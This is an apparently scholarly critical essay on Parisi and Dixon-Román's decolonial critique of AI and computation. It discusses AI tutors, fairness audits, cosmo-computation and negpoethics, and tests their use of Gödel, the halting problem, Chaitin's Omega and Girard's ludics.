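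Parisi's reply to the first group is good intellectual history. The objection to repurposing is less convincing, partly because she wants to "hack" recursive functions and experiment with unorthodox kinds of computing, which sounds like repurposing at a deeper level. A union that uses payroll data to prove wage theft has also achieved something, even if its spreadsheet software came from the same industry as the employer's.

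### Machines that stand in for teachers

In *Instrumentalizing Colonial Reason*, Dixon-Román (2026) applies the criticism to education. He uses "surrogate pedagogy" for technology that replaces a teacher or parent in a child's everyday learning, such as platforms that analyse pupils' work, educational video games that use AI, and robots for children. The term builds on Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's argument that the idea of machines standing in for human workers repeats older histories of erasing people.

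Dixon-Román starts from the philosophical split between a reasoning inner mind and an outer world for it to master. European thinkers credited themselves with such a mind and described colonised peoples as merely acted upon by outside forces. Engineers then tried to build that reasoning mind into machines. When such a machine teaches a child, he argues, it shapes the child "in the mold" of this supposedly self-determining subject, and this shaping is a form of racialisation. It affects the child's idea of what thinking is, as well as what the child learns about the subject being taught.

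He offers no study of children to support this, and human teachers can do the same thing, as Woodson's example of the history course shows. The scale may be new, though. Thousands of classrooms can use one company's tutor, so a single mistaken idea of good reasoning could reach all of them, whereas pupils who move between human teachers meet different prejudices. Researchers could test part of the claim by giving an AI tutor answers with the same reasoning in standard English and in Black American English, and comparing the marks and advice. Dixon-Román also insists that makers never fully control their machines. If so, these systems can't mould children completely, and some children will learn things from them that nobody planned.

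### What fairness researchers can answer

Fairness researchers can point to people their work has helped. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test a year later, the three companies in the original study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by roughly 18 to 30 percentage points. These improvements did not depend on first replacing the Western idea of the human. Someone who faces a wrongful arrest because of a mistaken face match urgently needs a lower error rate or a ban on the software.

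Some people in AI ethics share part of Parisi and Dixon-Román's worry. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* describes AI ethics workers who present their work as objective and quantitative so that colleagues will take it seriously, and others who speak from their own experience and find that colleagues dismiss it. A second version of the study, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), proposes "humble technical practices", which use numbers but make clear what the numbers can't show. For example, an audit might report error rates by skin type and add that they don't establish whether the police should have the program at all.

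The charge that AI ethics overlooks colonialism already had a prominent counterexample in 2020. That July, two months before Dixon-Román and Parisi's article, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published "Decolonial AI". Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. "Decolonial AI" traces colonial patterns in low-paid data work and in the testing of systems on people with weak legal protection. Mohamed, Png and Isaac asked AI researchers to question the assumptions behind their technical work, learn from the communities their systems affect, and build political communities with them. Dixon-Román and Parisi's abstract refers to "much of" the scholarship, so one exception doesn't refute their claim.

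Later work has moved further in this direction. *AI for Just Work* (2025) argues that ethical assumptions should shape the purpose of AI from the outset, and tests a different purpose, "just work", on generating medical images. In June 2026 FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, included a workshop on participatory technology futures. Its partner, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, presents reimagining AI as a way to draw on marginalised forms of knowing, alongside resisting and refusing it. Researchers still measure bias in the usual way, as in the 2026 Baltimore policing simulations, but it would now be hard to say that the field as a whole ignores whose knowledge counts.

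Parisi and Dixon-Román could answer that institutions can easily absorb a workshop. Morrison, in *Voluptuous Disintegration*, writes that elite universities and technology companies have been adept at capturing their critics and taking the politics out of the criticism. They could also start from negpoethics, their ethics of those whom the system negates, and ask whether the people a program sorts can change its target or shut it down. They could then accept a lower error rate as a real gain while denying that it is enough. But they would have to give up the stronger suggestion in Parisi's chapter that retooling is only an illusion, because the patients whom a corrected hospital program moves up the list do get treated.

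## How could computing be made differently, on their account?

Parisi and Dixon-Román think computing could take other forms because the order it now serves depends on things it can't produce itself. In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* they argue that a system running on feedback always needs something from outside, as a spam filter needs new spam to learn from. They see the same dependence on a much larger scale in capital, which they say "can do nothing without the subjection of the Other". Whatever the system takes in also changes it, so it never becomes closed. They find the same lack of closure in the mathematics of computing, and conclude that the Western model of technology can't be the only possible one.

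Parisi and Dixon-Román tell this as a story about apocalypse. They say European thinkers have kept imagining the end of the world, and rulers have used the fear of it to justify violence against the people they blame. Each apocalypse in this story marks a point where something falls outside the system's rules. So far the people in charge have responded by extending the rules, but Parisi and Dixon-Román hope that others could use such a moment to change them.

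The first step is weaker than it looks, because needing something from outside isn't always a weakness. Yuk Hui, whom they follow on recursion, also makes the less hopeful point that recursive algorithms "domesticate different forms of contingency in order to render them useful" (quoted in Díaz Alva 2023, *Technics and Contingency*). A spam filter, for example, improves with every new trick that spammers try on it. An unexpected event may therefore damage a system or improve it, and one can't tell which just from knowing that the system needs such events.

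### The halting problem

The mathematics begins with Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that if a workable set of axioms for arithmetic contains no contradictions, there is some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor refute. Adding that statement as a new axiom produces a larger system with an undecided statement of its own.

Turing's result of 1936 concerns programs. A program that counts to ten stops, and one that keeps counting until it reaches the largest whole number never does. Suppose a programmer had a checker, H, that took any program and any input and always correctly predicted whether the program would stop. The programmer could use H to write another program, D, which does the opposite of whatever H predicts:

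D(P) runs forever if H(P, P) = "stops"

D(P) stops if H(P, P) = "runs forever"

Here H(P, P) is the checker's prediction for a program P that receives its own text as input. The programmer runs D on D's own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so nobody can write a checker that is always right.

Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop, and can put a time limit on the others. Each program, on a given input, either stops or doesn't, but there is no single method for finding out which in every case.

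Parisi and Dixon-Román write that after Turing it was "no longer possible to know beforehand when particular computations would stop". That is too strong, since we can know beforehand that a program that counts to ten will stop. In their account, the system meets a problem its rules can't settle, adds an axiom to cover it, and carries on dividing and ruling until it meets the next one. They would replace this patching with "trans-infinite axioms that account for trans-infinite worlds", which seems to mean many sets of rules, none of them final.

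Parisi had been developing this idea since *Contagious Architecture* (2013). Webb (2026), in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, traces her term "the incomputable" to Gödel, Turing and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a number called Omega:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program p that stops, and |p| is the program's length in bits. With a suitable way of writing programs, Ω is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will stop. Anyone who knew its first thousand binary digits could work out which programs of up to a thousand bits stop. No program can therefore compute all the digits, and they follow no pattern. In a passage that Webb quotes, Parisi concludes that "randomness has become the condition of programming culture". But Ω is a precisely defined number that nobody needs for tasks such as running a payroll or forecasting burglaries, so we can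 infer little from its randomness about what most programmers do.

### Materials for another kind of computing

Parisi and Dixon-Román take one part of their alternative to the existing model of computing from Hui's cosmotechnics, the thesis that there are many kinds of technology, each tied to a culture's view of the cosmos. Hui opposes the idea that technology is the same human capacity everywhere. For example, a Chinese physician who treats an illness as an imbalance of yin and yang uses ideas that also explain the seasons. A drug company that tests the physician's herbs for active chemicals drops this cosmology, even if it keeps the remedy.

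Parisi and Dixon-Román use Hui's thesis to ask whether different accounts of the world could change how a machine reasons. They don't want computing to treat cultures the way the drug company treats the herbs, and they don't propose going back to a time before colonialism.

Ferreira da Silva's phrase "difference without separability" concerns how these accounts would relate to one another. *On Difference Without Separability* starts from European fear of refugees. She argues that Europeans can see refugees as strangers with fixed moral traits because modern thought pictures the world as separate parts arranged in one order. She finds two supports for this picture in Kant. Separability is the view that we can know things only as our own forms of perception and thought present them, and determinacy is the view that the mind's concepts decide what those things truly are. Hegel added sequentiality,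 which makes history a single line of development with Europe at the front. Later anthropologists such as Franz Boas explained human differences by culture instead of biology, but still divided humanity into separate units.

She contrasts this with quantum entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are linked in ways physicists can't explain by treating each particle on its own. She asks what would follow if people, too, were expressions of one another and of the whole they belong to. She proposes using the physics as a source of "poetical descriptors", which is sensible, since by her own account social theorists have borrowed from physics before and kept the idea of separation. At one point, though, she suggests more literally that humans are entangled with everything at the subatomic level. That would be equally true of a border guard and a refugee, and it wouldn't give the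 guard a reason to let the refugee in.

Parisi and Dixon-Román extend the criticism to programs that split a problem up, deal with the pieces in order and return a definite answer. They want a kind of computing whose parts change one another as they interact, and they think ludics, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 2001, may offer one. Logicians usually lay down rules and then ask which proofs obey them. Girard tried to start with interaction and recover the rules from it. Kazushige Terui's lecture slides, *Towards a logical foundation of computational complexity*, describe ludics as a "pre-logical framework upon which logic is built".

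The basic objects of Girard's ludics, called designs, are something between a proof and a strategy in a game. Two designs meet at an address, which Girard calls a locus, and exchange moves. If the exchange ends properly, rather than getting stuck or going on forever, each design has passed the other's test. A formula gets its meaning from the designs that pass the same tests. As an analogy, "soup or salad" on a menu can mean that the customer chooses and the kitchen must be ready to serve either, or that the kitchen chooses and the customer must be ready for either. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference shows only in the exchange between customer and kitchen.

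For Parisi and Dixon-Román, this means that a computer's rules and their meaning could shape each other. *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies* (Parisi, 2021) goes further and, according to its abstract, presents ludic logic as one possible way of overturning "sociogenic programming". It isn't obvious how a logic of tests would loosen a society's racial code. Parisi and Dixon-Román's description of Girard's loci as something other than discrete points is also misleading, because a locus in ludics is an address written as a list of whole numbers.

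### What would such a system do?

*Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* suggests some requirements for a different kind of computing but doesn't specify a system. A cosmo-computational system would have no master model into which everything else must be translated. Its parts would change the terms on which they interact, a process Parisi and Dixon-Román call "trans-ductive learning". If the system couldn't measure something, that would be a reason to rethink the measure.

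Suppose a state's land registry records one owner for each plot, while a herding people recognises rights to cross the land in certain seasons. A diverse registry might add a box marked "customary use", but the plot and its owner would remain the basic facts. Giving the herders their own database wouldn't be enough either, because the two databases would remain separate and the state would probably act on the one it already had. In a cosmo-computational registry, a dispute over a dry-season route would have to be able to change what both sides' software counts as land or as a right.

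It is unclear who would decide such a dispute, though the herders might well prefer to have a human involved. The essay imagines humans and other beings "knowledging together", but the Critical Computation Bureau's editorial for e-flux defines cosmo-computation as a fully automated system that supposedly has no human in the loop.

Parisi and Dixon-Román don't name a working example in the essay. The abstract of "Recursive apocalypse", by Dixon-Román and colleagues, offers "directions for technologies of political resistance" through cosmocomputation. Marenko's *Nonknowledge in Computation* combines Parisi's interest in what machines can't know with the Chinese idea of *wu wei*, or active non-action, but it too is a proposal for experiments.

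Some existing projects come fairly close. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition for the Māori language and licenses its data under a Māori principle of guardianship. The community controls the recordings and decides what they are used for, although the software relies on standard neural networks. Jon Corbett, a Métis artist and programmer, has been developing Cree#, a programming language that draws on Cree language and storytelling. Cree# goes further by changing how people write programs, but the programs still run on ordinary computers.

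Parisi and Dixon-Román demand that computation itself change, which might rule out both projects. If it does, it is hard to tell what they would accept. If they would accept these projects, then cosmo-computation already exists in part, and it depends more on who controls a system than on a new logic.

### From many technologies to negpoethics

They soon doubted that having many kinds of technology would be enough. The 2021 e-flux editorial warns that cosmo-computation "still maintains the specter of whiteness" and the legacies of racial capital. The Bureau's reason is partly that robots took over the role of enslaved workers in the industrial imagination, so even an unfamiliar kind of machine can inherit the idea of a servant with no claims of its own. The Bureau adds that retelling the history of technology from the colonies' side won't solve this, because a system presented as universal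 can celebrate local cultures without giving anything up.

In the abstract of "Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics" (2025), Dixon-Román and Parisi say that technodiversity "may not be enough" to break with a capitalist logic of war and extraction. This seems plausible, since a mining company could build its software around a local cosmology and keep mining. They therefore look for change in the revolt of dispossessed people. They say they treat noise as political, while other critics of AI treat it as a problem of knowledge. They see what the system fails to predict as partly the mark of a continuous rebellion, and they say this noise "is always there and cannot be canceled out".

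They place the rebellion in "the undercommon", which recalls *The Undercommons* (2013), where Stefano Harney and Fred Moten write about people who study and plan together inside institutions that don't recognise them. The word "negpoethics" probably comes from "black feminist poethics", a term Ferreira da Silva (2018) uses in *In the Raw* for a practice of imagining the world without separability, determinacy or sequentiality, to help end the world as it is now organised.

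Uber and Lyft drivers at a Washington airport provide a mild example of noise as politics. In 2019 a local television station reported that they were switching off their apps together for a few minutes, so that the software registered a shortage and raised fares. The drivers were bargaining over pay, which the pricing system processed as a fluctuation in supply. Their disruption was deliberate, unlike that caused by the Gemini images Parisi interprets as noise. The companies could respond by changing the pricing rule, as a recursive system would.

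The revision improves the theory because in 2025 the hope rests on people, who can act, whereas in 2020 much of it rested on a limit in logic that exists whatever anyone does. But the claim that noise can't be cancelled is little evidence that these people will win. If some resistance is always there, it was also there through centuries of slavery. Governments have crushed many revolts, and the noise that remained did little for the people who died in them.

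### How much can the theorems support?

Published criticism of this use of computability theory concerns how much a formal limit matters once computers are at work in the world. Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, responds to a debate about M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher who also builds on Gödel and Turing. Fazi argues that computation can produce something new through its formal rules alone, even when nothing goes wrong, and *Machines That Create* (2024) revisits her argument in light of generative AI. As his title indicates, Hansen denies that computation exists by itself. His objection is to Fazi, but it would also apply to Parisi wherever she relies on the theorems alone. It has less force against her work with Dixon-Román, which always places computers within a history of race and capital.

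Another difficulty comes from the media theorist Alexander Galloway, whom Webb quotes with approval. Galloway describes part of the history of computing as "the history of the uncomputable being colonized by the computable", and says randomness has become "fully industrial". Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture. Parisi could reply that such noise isn't incomputable in Turing's strict sense, since an ordinary program can supply it. But incomputability in that sense has even less to do with the industry. Webb, who is sympathetic to Parisi, concedes that the halting problem has not meaningfully influenced many developers of large language models.

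Apart from these published criticisms, one can object on mathematical grounds that undecidability applies to everyone, whatever their politics. Nobody can write a program that determines, for every possible program, whether it will halt. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a program that could inspect every possible program and always tell whether its results would be, for example, racially biased. This limits regulators at least as much as the companies they regulate. Undecidability also doesn't explain why forecasts fail. PredPol's formula for predicting crime always gives an answer, which may be wrong because of bad records or because burglars are hard to predict.

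The halting problem also didn't break the universal model of computing, though Parisi and Dixon-Román say it did. In the paper that contains the result, Turing described a universal machine that can do the work of any other computing machine, given the right instructions. Turrini, in *Abitare l'incomputabile*, quotes Turing's thesis that the numbers such machines can compute "include all numbers which could naturally be regarded as computable". The thesis has held up, so any two general-purpose programming languages can compute the same things, whatever cultures they come from. Computing can still differ in many ways, because people choose what to compute, from which records and for whose benefit, but a theorem about halting doesn't determine those choices.

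Ludics doesn't escape this limit either. Terui's *Computational ludics* shows that designs generated from a finite description capture exactly the sets that a Turing machine can list. Designs that must also be "cut-free", as in Girard's original definition, capture only what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Such a machine can check whether a message contains an even number of 1s, but not whether a long formula has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Arbitrary infinite designs can capture any set, but most of them have no finite description to give a computer.

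Parisi and Dixon-Román could fairly answer that they want a different source of meaning and don't need more computing power. Ludics does offer a different source of meaning, but every design in it has to follow the same definitions of a move and a successful exchange. Two cultures that met through ludics would first have to accept Girard's definitions, which would then be the universal mediator that cosmo-computation is meant to do without.

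The name "divide and conquer" proves little about the technique, so their case against it needs other support. When Terranova and Chambers write of a "global matrix of division and conquest", they are describing what states have done in the Mediterranean. A better criticism is that splitting up a problem works best when the pieces don't affect one another, and in a city they usually do. A program that forecasts crime for each area from that area's records alone will miss what happens when patrols in one district push drug dealing into the next. This criticism is close to Ferreira da Silva's point about separability.

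The best defence of the whole argument is to read incompleteness as an analogy. The standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. If the axioms are consistent, mathematicians can add either the hypothesis or its denial without contradiction, and the two choices lead to different mathematics. This illustrates what Parisi and Dixon-Román mean when they want a system to "become more than one". A society's rules may likewise leave open how people should extend them, and if they do, anyone who presents one extension as the only possible one is wrong.

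The analogy can't be used to determine which extension is fairer, or whether anyone will have the power to choose it. Parisi and Dixon-Román sometimes treat it as more than an analogy, as when they write that the incompleteness exposed by computing machines "precipitated the apocalyptic end of Man". It is hard to see how Gödel's theorem contributed to the end of colonial empires, which lost their territories through wars, strikes, independence movements and their own rising costs.

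### New thoughts in a police department

Scannell has a different doubt, which would remain even if the mathematics worked as Parisi and Dixon-Román want it to. *Machining Coloniality and Learning Otherwise* grants that computers have an enormous capacity for new or "alien" thought, but says this "sometimes seems of little moment" where people use machines to repeat a racial order. For example, a program owned by the police might find a pattern in burglaries that no detective had noticed, but the police would still use it to send officers to a street, and what they did there would depend on the officers.

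Scannell doesn't think Western reason is all that machines could learn, and ends the chapter by asking what a world that embraced machines' strangeness might look like. Parisi and Dixon-Román could add that a machine's capacity to find unexpected patterns isn't limited to police use. Labour inspectors could use similar methods on their existing computers to look for unpaid wages, which would give employers reason to worry about the software.
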